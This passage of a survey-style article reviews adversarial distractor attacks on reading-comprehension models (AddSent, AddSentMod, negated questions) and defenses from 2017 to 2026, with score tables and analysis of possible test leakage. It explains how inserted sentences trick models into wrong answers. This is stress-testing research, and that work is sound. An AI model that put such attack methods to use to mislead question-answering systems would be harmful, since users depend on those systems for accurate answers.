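Anyone who understands the sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago knows that it isn't about Tesla. A system that answers Chicago has missed something essential to the sentence's meaning, which is a good reason to doubt that it understood the sentence. But a single failure doesn't show that the system never understands or that it couldn't learn to. AddSent fooled BiDAF, among other systems, yet Lai and colleagues trained the same design to choose between candidates with fair success when the training data didn't let it rely on the answer type alone.

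One defense of the systems is that people use shortcuts too, which test designers have long had to consider. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests (2023)* notes that candidates may be able to answer many questions from the first sentence, or from general knowledge without the passage. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers still scored 31.7 on questions with nearly all their words removed, presumably by guessing what the questions were about.

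This reply shows that a reader can use a shortcut and still understand the passage, but it doesn't remove the difference between people and the SQuAD systems. A random distractor lowered the 2017 systems' scores by far more points than it lowered people's. A person who skims for a city may still notice that the sentence is about someone else, but the systems often failed to make this distinction, even though the passage contained the information they needed.

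It is also reasonable for a model to learn a cue that works in the training data. If every training answer is in the first sentence, the examples don't show that answers can be anywhere else. A model that looks only there has made no mistake by the standard it was trained on, and its score on similar questions is genuine. Ko and colleagues accept that this is natural, but argue that systems should not rely on position because later passages may not follow the same pattern.

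Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. The training procedure did what its designers specified, which was less than they wanted. Someone who uses a reading system wants the answer to the question, and most users would not accept "the city in the most similar sentence" instead if they knew the two could differ. Much of the blame therefore lies with the data. Sen and Saffari similarly conclude that models do not need to learn reading comprehension to do well on these datasets.

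Sen and Saffari negated test questions, for instance by changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often BERT still gave the original answer. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, scored 68.9 against the original answers, almost as high as its 73.5 on the normal questions, so it had largely ignored the negation. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored only 2.0, but this doesn't necessarily show that it understood negation. In SQuAD 2.0's training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" have no answer, so the model could do well by declining to answer whenever it saw one of those words.

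## Training on distractor sentences, 2017 to 2026

If SQuAD's training data is much of the problem, the simplest remedy is to add distractor sentences to the training passages. A system that picks the sentence most like the question will then make mistakes in training, and correcting them should push it toward comparing names and dates. Several groups have tried this since 2017, and scores on adversarial passages usually rise. It is hard to tell whether the system now compares the facts in a sentence with the question or has only learned to recognize the distractors it trained on.

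### Retraining BiDAF

Jia and Liang tried training on distractor sentences in the same paper that introduced the attack. Paying crowdworkers to correct distractors for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences from the program's first three steps. They trained one BiDAF network from scratch on the original examples plus versions with these sentences added, and another on the original examples alone for comparison.

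They also wrote a variant of AddSent, called AddSentMod, that puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage. It also uses a new list of fake answers, so the fake person is Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean.

| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining cut the AddSent gap from 41.0 points to 4.7 and lowered the SQuAD score by less than a point. But the retrained network scores 31 points lower on AddSentMod than on AddSent, because most of what it learned works only on AddSent. AddSentMod is no harder in itself, since the ordinary network does about equally badly on both attacks.

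Jia and Liang infer that the network had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both cues work on the altered passages because the last sentence is always the distractor, and the same few fake answers, one for each of 26 types, recur and are almost never right. Neither cue requires comparing the distractor with the question. Ko and colleagues' BERT also relied on position, having learned where the answers always were.

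The model can't have ignored the last sentence of every passage, though, because ordinary SQuAD passages sometimes have the answer there, and its SQuAD score barely fell. Perhaps it rejected a last sentence only when something else marked it as a distractor, such as a familiar fake answer. It can't have needed bad grammar to recognize distractors, because crowdworkers had corrected the sentences in the AddSent test.

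### A few hundred examples

A network can pick up such cues from very little data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained finished models a little further on examples from a challenge test and compared their scores on the ordinary and challenge tests before and after. If the gap between the two scores closes and the ordinary score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score moves, the weakness lies in the model. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge examples conflict with the original ones, perhaps because only one of the two sets contains a shortcut.

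Training BiDAF on 400 examples with distractor sentences closed more than 60% of the gap between its SQuAD and adversarial scores, but lowered its SQuAD score by about 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the distractor's fixed position at the end of the passage.

A closed gap can be misleading, as another of their tests shows. In that test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another when both involve quantities. One model closed the gap entirely after training on 100 examples. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few, since three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the test correctly.

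In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) checked the suspicion about position directly. They trained ELECTRA-small further on AddOneSent examples, then tested it on the same passages with the sentences in random order. One version used randomly chosen training examples, and another used the most ambiguous ones, those on which the model's F1 varied most over five rounds of training.

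| Further training | SQuAD F1 | AddOneSent F1 | AddOneSent F1, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Before the extra training, shuffling lowered the model's score by 2 points. Afterward it lowered the score by more than 7 points in both versions, so roughly half of the improvement depended on the distractor staying at the end. Chen and Tanrikulu are more hopeful about the ambiguous examples, because the shuffled score kept rising as they added more of them. That score rose further than it did with random examples, but the model relied just as much on position.

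Even the shuffled scores may be too high, because Chen and Tanrikulu took their training examples from the 1,787 items of the AddOneSent collection and don't mention removing those examples from the test. The model got slightly worse on TriviaQA, which has no added distractors, so the training brought no general improvement in reading.

### Distractors that vary

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove both cues from the training data. Their generator, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. A fake city, for example, can be any city that answers another question.

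Random placement makes position uninformative. Take a passage of five sentences in which each is equally likely to contain the answer. If the distractor always goes at the end, the last of the six sentences never contains the answer. If it is equally likely to go into any of the six possible places, the last sentence contains the answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{5}{6}=\frac{1}{6}$$

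because the answer must have been in the original last sentence and the distractor must have gone somewhere before it. Every other place has the same probability.

Wang and Bansal used a stronger network than Jia and Liang had. It combined BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, a language model that represents each word according to its context. In January 2018 it ranked third among single systems on the SQuAD leaderboard. Distractor examples made up 20% of its training data. They tested it on AddSent, two variants that differ from it only in where the distractor goes, and AddSentMod.

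| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor first | Distractor anywhere | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training with AddSentDiverse gave nearly the same score on all four attacks. Training with AddSent gave a score 2.6 points higher on AddSent itself but far lower scores on the other three, so testing only on AddSent would have favored the worse defense.

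The table also shows the separate effects of the two changes that Jia and Liang had made together. For the network trained with AddSent distractors, moving the distractor from the end to the beginning lowered its score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore the much more important cue. In a separate comparison of networks trained with distractors in random places, unfamiliar fake answers lowered scores by 3.7 points if training had used a fixed list of fake answers, and by less than half a point if it had used varied ones.

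Wang and Bansal also trained networks with the distractor always in one part of the passage.

| Distractor's place in training | AddSent (distractor last) | Distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| Last | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

The network trained with distractors in the middle had no training examples with one at either end, yet it scored above 74 on both tests. It can't have done this by avoiding a fixed place, so it must have learned something about the distractor sentences themselves. It may have learned to detect that a distractor has the wrong name or date, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. But the distractors in training and testing all come from the same word replacements and the same 50 or so sentence patterns, so the results are also consistent with the network having learned to recognize the style of a question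 that a program has turned into a statement.

### How much the word features add

Wang and Bansal also gave the network two new features for each word in the question and passage, which indicate whether the other text contains a synonym of that word and whether it contains an antonym. Networks usually represent words by the contexts in which they occur. "Domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts, so a network may treat them as nearly the same word. The new features use WordNet to mark them as opposites.

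| Network | Training data | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| With word features | SQuAD only | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Standard | With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With word features | With AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The new data and the features together add 36.5 points on AddSent. The data adds 34.5 points on its own and 34.3 points when added after the features, which add 2.2 points on their own. In either order, the data accounts for about 94% of the improvement.

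The features add 2.2 points against distractors when the training data has no distractors and 2.0 when it does. These figures don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the features help against distractors only when the training data includes them. Wang and Bansal reason that ordinary SQuAD has too few examples that show how to use the features. The features do more for the ordinary SQuAD score, which distractor training lowers by 1.2 points for the standard network and only 0.1 for the network with features.

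The gain from the features may also overstate their usefulness, because both the features and AddSent take antonyms from WordNet. The features do not help with swapped names, which caused many of the remaining mistakes. About a third of the final network's errors on AddSent came from the distractor, and most of the rest were on questions it already got wrong without one.

*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes increasing variety further by adding several AddSentDiverse distractors to the same passage, partly to leave fewer patterns for a model to learn.

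### Questions without answers

Another way to change the data is to keep the same passages but add questions they don't answer, so that systems have to learn to reject spans as well as choose them. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built SQuAD 2.0 for this purpose, adding 53,775 such questions.

"Know What You Don't Know" (2018) asked crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that were relevant to a paragraph and had a tempting wrong answer in it. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a system looking for the name of a law near the right words will choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The tempting answer works like an AddSent distractor, except that the paragraph contains no correct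 answer.

These questions were hard for the systems of the time. The best of the three that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD but 66.3 on the new version. People scored 89.5 on the new version, and a program that never gave an answer would have scored 48.9.

The researchers also generated unanswerable questions automatically, using the word replacements from AddSent's first step. After training on these questions, the same system scored 89.6 on a development set that included them, compared with 67.6 when people wrote the unanswerable questions for both training and testing. Systems can evidently learn to detect AddSent's replacements easily. The human-written questions were more varied. In a sample of 100, 21 used swapped names, numbers or dates, and 20 used antonyms. Many of the others were about information missing from the paragraph, such as who discovered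 a bacterium that is mentioned only as the cause of a disease.

Learning to reject tempting answers might also help against distractors. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either version of SQuAD. (SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that learns by filling in missing runs of words.) They then evaluated the models on answerable questions only, with one AddOneSent-style distractor added to the end of each passage.

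| Model | Attacked F1, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Attacked F1, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Attacked F1, SQuAD 2.0 and forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 changed the mistake the models made, from giving the distractor's answer to declaring the question unanswerable. In one example, the answer is Nevada and the distractor offers Dartford. The RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 answered Dartford, while the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 declared the question unanswerable. Across the test, RoBERTa switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions after training on SQuAD 1.1 and on 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 2.0 model also switched from a right answer to none on another 20.5%, so the new training seems to have made it worse when both kinds of mistake are counted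 together.

When Tran and colleagues removed the option of declining, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 beat those trained on SQuAD 1.1 by 5 to 7 points under attack and matched them on unaltered passages. They call this hidden robustness. The advantage must have come largely from questions that the SQuAD 2.0 models had not declined under attack. On the questions they had declined, RoBERTa's second choice scored 44.7, while the version trained on SQuAD 1.1 scored 50.3, and only SpanBERT's second choices were better than its counterpart's answers.

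The improvement also appeared on five datasets that the models had not trained on. When again forced to answer, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 averaged 42.3 under attack and the others 39.3, although the SQuAD 2.0 models scored slightly lower without the attack. These gains are modest, but they can't have come from learning where distractors go, because the models had seen no added distractors in training. However, forcing an answer makes sense only when someone already knows that the passage contains one.

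Tran and colleagues then designed an attack to exploit the habit of declining to answer. It creates a distractor by turning the question into a statement and negating an adjective. One question asks which choice people typically leave independent when they want to keep a discussion abstract, and the distractor ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent." The distractor doesn't affect the right answer, "encoding", which is still in the passage. The three models lost between 57 and 61 points and changed from a right answer to no answer on about 40% of the questions. They seem to have learned from the new data to find the sentence most like the question and to decline if it contradicts the question, without looking for a better match. Tran and colleagues report no scores on this attack for models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness is new.

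### A near-perfect score in 2026

The highest scores come from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (January 2026), in which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained two sizes of ELECTRA, with 14 million and 110 million parameters, on a mix of AddSent examples and ordinary SQuAD questions. They report exact match, which is stricter than F1.

| Model | Distractor share of training data | SQuAD EM | AddSent EM |
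|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | None | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| 14 million | 10% | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 million | 20% | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| 14 million | 30% | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| 14 million | 50% | 44.9 | 45.6 |
| 110 million | None | 85.5 | 68.9 |
| 110 million | 20% | 90.0 | 88.4 |

The small model gained 12.6 points on AddSent at its best setting but lost 15.3 on SQuAD. The larger one gained 19.5 on AddSent and also improved on SQuAD. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacked the capacity to learn both kinds of example, and that a larger model removes the trade-off.

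They then added a penalty aimed at swapped names. For a question whose answer is a name, date or similar item, software finds up to five other items of the same type in the passage. If *S* is the model's score for the right answer and *S<sub>i</sub>* its score for the *i*th alternative, the penalty is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S}}{e^{S}+\sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

The penalty is large when an alternative answer scores close to or above the right one. Weighting the penalty equally with the ordinary training objective raised the larger model's scores to 89.9 on AddSent and 90.7 on SQuAD, nearly closing the gap between them.

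### Whether the test questions were in the training data

The SQuAD score of 90.0 is suspiciously high. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced these models, reports an exact match of 84.5 on the development set for the 110-million-parameter version after ordinary training. A version three times as large reached 89.7. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's model scored slightly higher with about 12,000 training examples, although the full SQuAD training set has 87,599.

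They report 10,570 SQuAD training examples. The official training set is much larger, but the development set, on which they measured the SQuAD score, has exactly 10,570 questions. The match could be a coincidence, and elsewhere the paper gives the same number for the whole training mixture. More likely, they trained on the development set, in which case the score of 90.0 is for questions the model had already seen with their answers.

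The AddSent release on Hugging Face has no official training portion, only a single test collection of 3,560 items that Jia and Liang built from the SQuAD development set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 of these items, almost exactly half, and don't explain how they kept the training and test items apart.

Even a clean division of the items would not separate the questions. The release contains each original question plus a separate item for each worker's version of the distractor. "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" can therefore occur several times with the same passage, the same answer and slightly different distractors. If a question has *m* items and someone assigns each to training or testing at random with equal chances, the probability that a test item has at least one other version in the training half is

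$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{m-1}$$

For a question with one original and three altered versions, this is 7/8. A model could then get the test item right by remembering the answer. If the training data also included the whole development set, it contained every AddSent question at least once.

This explanation could still hold even though the small model's SQuAD score fell, when training on the test questions should have raised it. According to the paper, the larger model's training started from the general pre-trained ELECTRA, not from a version already trained on SQuAD. If the small model started the same way, three passes over a small training set may have been too few for it to learn the task or memorize the answers, while the larger model did one or both. That would explain both results, but only the code or data could confirm it.

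If the overlap is real, the experiment shows that a 110-million-parameter model can fit ordinary and distractor examples at the same time, but provides little evidence about its performance on new passages. If there was no overlap, the experiment shows that the larger model can learn to resist AddSent without losing accuracy on SQuAD. In both cases, the same program generated the training and test distractors and placed them at the end of the passage, so the model could have used the cues that BiDAF learned in 2017.

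Before distractor training, the larger model scored 7.3 points higher than the small one on SQuAD and 14.9 points higher on AddSent. This comparison doesn't depend on the mixed training data, and it agrees with the leaderboard pattern of adversarial scores rising faster than ordinary ones. The size of the AddSent lead is uncertain, however, because one breakdown of the small model's results counts 1,471 correct answers out of 3,560, or 41%, while the main results give 54.0%.

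### Holding out the attack

In their retraining experiment, Jia and Liang trained a model on distractors for SQuAD's training articles and tested it on different articles. The AddSent score still overstated the model's robustness, because the training and test distractors appeared in the same position and used the same list of fake answers. Testing a defense therefore requires holding out the kind of attack as well as the individual examples.

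One can measure how much of a defense survives by dividing its gain on a changed attack by its gain on the familiar one.

| Model and added training data | Gain on familiar attack | Changed attack | Gain on changed attack | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, AddSent distractors | 35.6 | AddSentMod | 4.9 | 14% |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, AddSent distractors | 37.1 | AddSentMod | 4.9 | 13% |
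| ELECTRA-small, 500 ambiguous examples | 12.4 | Shuffled sentences | 7.0 | 56% |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, AddSentDiverse distractors | 34.5 | AddSentMod | 35.1 | 102% |

The stronger network in the second row scores higher than BiDAF on every test, but no more of its gain from training on repetitive distractors transfers to different ones. Training on more varied distractors improved transfer.

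The 102% figure should be treated with some caution because AddSentMod was not really a held-out attack for Wang and Bansal. It differs from AddSent in the distractor's position and the fake answers, the two properties they chose to vary in training after reading about AddSentMod. Their result shows that this variety removes the two known cues. Testing for unknown cues would require an attack that differs in some other way, such as distractors written by people or made with different sentence patterns.

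The best held-out attack depends on what the defense is supposed to have taught the system. If the claim is that a system now compares names and dates, the new distractors should also have wrong names and dates but differ from the training distractors in every other respect. Random strings of words would be a poor test of that claim, because a system could reject them without comparing anything.

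Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh made 715 extra distractors of four kinds, based on paraphrases, swapped names, negation and numbers. They added all four kinds to the training data and tested on AddSent, where the larger model's score fell slightly, from 88.4 to 86.1. They could have measured whether variety helped against an unfamiliar kind of distractor, which AddSent can't show, by training on three kinds and testing on the fourth with new passages. They planned to test on AddOneSent next, but that would add little because its distractors are a random selection from AddSent's.

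Training against a very different attack seems to give little protection from distractors. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) used a method from image recognition, which changes the numbers representing each word in the direction that most increases the model's error. A BERT model trained this way had the best scores in the comparison on AddSent and AddOneSent, mainly because it was also better on ordinary questions. KAR, a system designed to use WordNet's data on how words are related, had the smallest gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy.

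## Systems redesigned to resist distractors, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, several teams tried to make systems more resistant to distractor sentences by changing the network or its training objective, while still training only on ordinary SQuAD. A system trained on distractors can learn where they usually appear and which fake answers recur. Because these systems were not trained on them, any improvement from a new design must have another source.

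The first evidence for new designs came from Mnemonic Reader. Jia and Liang noticed that it beat the other systems of 2017 by about 6 points on AddSent, although its SQuAD score was unremarkable. They guessed that this was because of its self-alignment layer, which compares the passage with itself.

### Comparing the passage with itself

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe the layer as part of an improved version of the system. By the time the layer runs, the network represents each passage word as a list of numbers that also reflects the question. Call the list for the *j*th word *h<sub>j</sub>*. The layer measures the similarity of every pair of passage words, then gives each word a weighted average of the whole passage:

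$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} f(h_i, h_j) & i \neq j \\ 0 & i = j \end{cases} \qquad\quad \tilde h_j = \sum_i \operatorname{softmax}(B_{:j})_i\, h_i$$

The softmax function turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The network uses these weights to average the representations of the words in the passage, then merges the average with each word's own representation. In the passage about Tesla, the representation of "Prague" can take in information from "Tesla" and "1880" however far away those words are. Jia and Liang reasoned that this helps the system gather all the evidence for the right answer and so become more confident in it than in the fake one.

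Neither team tested the guess by removing the self-alignment layer. Hu and colleagues tried twelve variants of their system, which compares the passage with the question and with itself in three rounds. Using two rounds instead of three lowered the score by only 0.2 points, but every variant kept some self-alignment, and the team scored the variants only on ordinary SQuAD.

The improved system scored 86.3 on SQuAD, 58.5 on AddSent and 67.0 on AddOneSent. It scored 7.8 points higher on SQuAD and 11.9 points higher on AddSent than the single-model Mnemonic Reader of 2017, which is about what the leaderboard trend predicts for a stronger system. It also used ELMo word representations, learned from general text, so not all of the gain came from the new design.

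Self-alignment is not enough by itself, since BiDAF with self-attention fell below the leaderboard trend. Wang and Bansal's network added ELMo to that combination and came within 2 points of the improved Mnemonic Reader on SQuAD, but was still 16 points behind it on AddSent. Self-alignment may still help when combined with something else in Mnemonic Reader.

### Choosing a sentence before answering

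If a distractor works by drawing the system to the wrong sentence, one remedy is to choose the sentence first and hide the rest of the passage. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) did this in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, mainly to save computing time. Their selector scores each sentence separately on whether it is enough to answer the question. A question-answering network then receives only the chosen text.

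The selector started with the weights of a network that had learned to answer questions from the correct sentence alone. Its training data marked a sentence as wrong if that network could not answer from it, even when the sentence contained the answer. Training also made the selector's scores comparable across sentences of the same passage. On ordinary SQuAD, its top choice was the right sentence 91.2% of the time.

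They tested it with two networks, DCN+ and the simpler S-Reader.

| Network | Text it sees | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | Whole passage | 83.1 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| DCN+ | One selected sentence | 79.2 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| S-Reader | Whole passage | 79.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | One selected sentence | 78.7 | 58.5 | 66.5 |

These adversarial scores are suspiciously high. S-Reader's 57.7 on the whole passage is about 15 points above the leaderboard trend, although nothing in its design is meant to resist distractors. Min and colleagues probably averaged over every item in the released files, as Sugawara and colleagues did, which gives higher scores than the official method. The files include 1,000 unaltered questions, which make up a share *w* of 28% of the AddSent file and 56% of the AddOneSent file. If so, the score on altered items alone is

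$$\text{altered} = \frac{\text{reported} - w \times \text{ordinary}}{1 - w}$$

For S-Reader with the whole passage, this gives 49.0 from one file and 49.5 from the other. The two files also agree to within about 2 points for the other three rows. This agreement is expected if the guess is right, because the altered items in both files come from the same set of distractors.

On this reading, selection raised DCN+ from about 40 to 52 on passages with a distractor, but S-Reader only from 49 to 51. The two networks then score almost the same because the selector makes the important decision. The selector shares its encoder design with S-Reader, which may be why S-Reader gains so little.

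Most of the remaining errors also come from the selector. When Min and colleagues supplied the correct sentence by hand, DCN+ scored 84.2 on AddSent. If the model scores zero whenever it is given the wrong sentence, a score of 52 means that the selector found the right one for only about three fifths of the altered passages. It chose the Prague sentence over the one about Tadakatsu, but it often chose the distractor, as the networks had.

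The whole-passage scores also count against Jia and Liang's guess. S-Reader resists distractors better than DCN+, even though DCN+ has two rounds of self-alignment and S-Reader has none.

Selecting a single sentence fails when a question needs two. In one passage, a sentence says that a book promoted the doctrine of uniformitarianism, and the next describes the doctrine, beginning "This theory states". For a question about which theory that is, the selector picked the description and left out the sentence with the name. A more flexible version, which selects as many sentences as seem necessary, included the right one 99.3% of the time with an average of 1.9 sentences. But selecting a second sentence gives a distractor another chance to be included, and Min and colleagues reported adversarial scores only for the one-sentence version.

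### Connecting related words

In *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang and Jiang (2018) argued that people resist misleading sentences because they know how words relate to each other. A reader who knows that Brooklyn is a borough can answer "In what borough is the garment business prominent?" from a sentence that mentions Brooklyn without calling it a borough. Their system, KAR, takes this knowledge from WordNet.

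A program first follows chains of relations in WordNet. Keratin is a substance in feathers, feathers are part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird, so three steps connect "keratin" to "parrot". For every word in the question and passage, the program lists the positions of passage words within three steps of it. The average word has 2.2 such connections.

KAR uses the lists in two places. When it compares the question with the passage, it adds to each word a summary of the passage words connected to it. When it compares the passage with itself, each word can draw only on its connected words. Wang and Jiang considered ordinary self-alignment distracting because most words in a passage are unrelated. Jia and Liang reasoned nearly the opposite, crediting the layer's ability to relate distant parts of a passage.

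To test the WordNet connections, they replaced both mechanisms with ordinary ones from earlier systems.

| System | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| KAR with ordinary attention | 80.7 | 52.3 | 63.2 |

The connections improve scores on all three tests, but most of the gain looks like general improvement. On the leaderboard, a system that scores 4.2 points higher on SQuAD scores an average of 6.3 points higher on AddSent. KAR gained 7.8 points on AddSent, 1.5 more than that average. On AddOneSent, its gain was 2.9 points above the corresponding average.

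KAR without its connections scored 9 points above the AddSent trend, and Wang and Jiang do not explain why. Part of the gap may come from how they ran or averaged the test, since they describe AddSent passages as containing several misleading sentences each, while the official test adds one at a time. Comparing their own two versions is therefore more reliable than comparing either with other teams' systems.

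The lists record only that two words are connected, not how. A synonym and a loosely related word look the same, so the connections alone cannot show that a distractor has replaced a word with one that means something else. The SQuAD score was 82.8 with synonyms only and rose to 84.9 when connections included chains of up to three steps, but it fell to 83.8 with chains of up to five.

### Changing the training objective

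*QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) kept BERT's network but changed the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a system only for predicting the answer's start and end positions correctly, which it can often do by using a shortcut. Yeh and Chen added a second reward for answer representations that carry information about the surrounding text.

The measure is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated and grows as each reveals more about the other:

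$$\mathrm{MI}(X,Y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X,Y)\,\|\,p(X)\,p(Y)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the two quantities are from being independent. Computing it exactly is impractical, so Yeh and Chen trained a small classifier to tell matching pairs of representations from mismatched pairs, which combine representations from different training examples. The better the classifier can do this, the more information the two representations in a matching pair must share.

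They applied the idea at two scales. A local constraint pairs a word of the answer with the other answer words and the five words on either side. A global constraint pairs a summary of the whole answer with every other word of the passage and question. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{span}} + \gamma L_{\text{info}}$$

where *L*<sub>span</sub> is the ordinary loss, *L*<sub>info</sub> combines the two constraints and γ, the weight of the addition, is 0.3.

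| Training | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| With the local constraint | not reported | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| With the global constraint | not reported | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| With both | 88.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 |

The adversarial scores rose while the SQuAD score stayed the same, so a general improvement in the model cannot explain the change. But the gains are small, and every figure is the best of at least three runs.

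Yeh and Chen saw the larger gain on AddSent as a sign of more humanlike reasoning. But 2.0 of the 3.5 points came from a smaller difference between AddSent and AddOneSent, so the system may have become more consistent across wordings of a distractor without getting much better at rejecting its content. The mismatched pairs come from other training examples, usually about other subjects, so the classifier never has to separate the true evidence from a similar sentence in the same passage.

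### Matching the question part by part

*Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (Chen and Durrett, 2020) is the most direct attempt to make a system check names and dates. The system must match each part of the question to a part of the passage. In one example, the question is what day Super Bowl 50 was played. The passage gives February 7, 2016, and the distractor gives August 18, 1991 as the date of a "Champ Bowl". To choose the distractor's date, the system has to match "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl", so the mistake is visible.

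Standard software first turns the question and the passage into separate networks, whose nodes are actions and the people, things, places and times involved in them. It links each action to its participants and connects different mentions of the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game".

BERT then scores how well each question node *q<sub>i</sub>* matches each passage node. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the passage node chosen for *q<sub>i</sub>*, the score of a whole alignment **a** is the sum

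$$f(\mathbf a) = \sum_i S(q_i, c_{a_i})$$

The system searches for the alignment with the highest total score. Neighboring parts of the question must match nodes no more than three links apart in the passage, so the system cannot take the event from one place and an unrelated date from another. The node matched to the question phrase, such as "what day", determines the sentence from which an ordinary BERT system extracts the answer.

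SQuAD doesn't include correct alignments, so Chen and Durrett built them automatically from word overlap and the known answer. For each example, training minimizes

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{\mathbf a}\big[f(\mathbf a) + \operatorname{Ham}(\mathbf a, \mathbf a^*)\big] - f(\mathbf a^*)\Big)$$

where **a**\* is the constructed alignment and Ham counts the nodes on which another alignment differs from it. The constructed alignment must therefore beat every alternative by a margin that grows with the number of differences.

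| System | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddSent F1, altered only | AddOneSent F1 | AddOneSent F1, altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.8 | 61.8 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 52.6 |
| Sub-part alignment | 84.7 | 65.8 | 47.1 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

Alignment lowers the score on SQuAD by 3.1 points and raises it by more than 7 on passages that contain a distractor. Based on the AddOneSent figures, alignment gives the better average when more than about 29% of passages contain a distractor.

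Checking the whole question accounts for only part of the benefit. On AddSent's altered passages, for questions that the software could parse, a version that matched each part independently scored 46.8. Searching for a consistent alignment raised the score to 50.5.

Chen and Durrett's overall AddSent score for BERT is also puzzling, because it is almost 11 points higher than the 51.0 scored by Yeh and Chen's BERT of the same size. Chen and Durrett's overall scores are consistent with a test in which about half the questions are unaltered, compared with about a fifth in the official test. With the official mixture, their BERT would score about 50 and the alignment system about 55. They report that their system beats KAR and other earlier work, but this result probably depends on the difference in scoring, whereas the improvement over their own BERT does not.

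### Declining to answer

The system can also use the alignment score for each part of the question to decide when to decline to answer. Chen and Durrett tested a strict rule that a part of the question containing a name can match only a passage node with exactly the same name. With this rule, the system answered 60% of the altered questions and scored 71.4 on them, 8.6 points more than it had scored on the full set. It also rejected many questions it could have answered. If declined questions count as zero, its score on the full set falls from about 63 to 43.

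A softer rule compares the weakest match in the chosen alignment with the best match anywhere in that example. A large difference suggests that one part of the question has no real counterpart. This rule gave a higher score than the strict rule when the system answered the same share of questions under both.

On passages with distractors, the answers BERT was most confident about were very often wrong, so filtering answers by confidence would keep many of the mistakes the distractors caused. Chen and Durrett suggest that BERT is most confident when a sentence closely resembles the question, and AddSent builds its distractors to resemble the question.

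### Which designs rise above the trend

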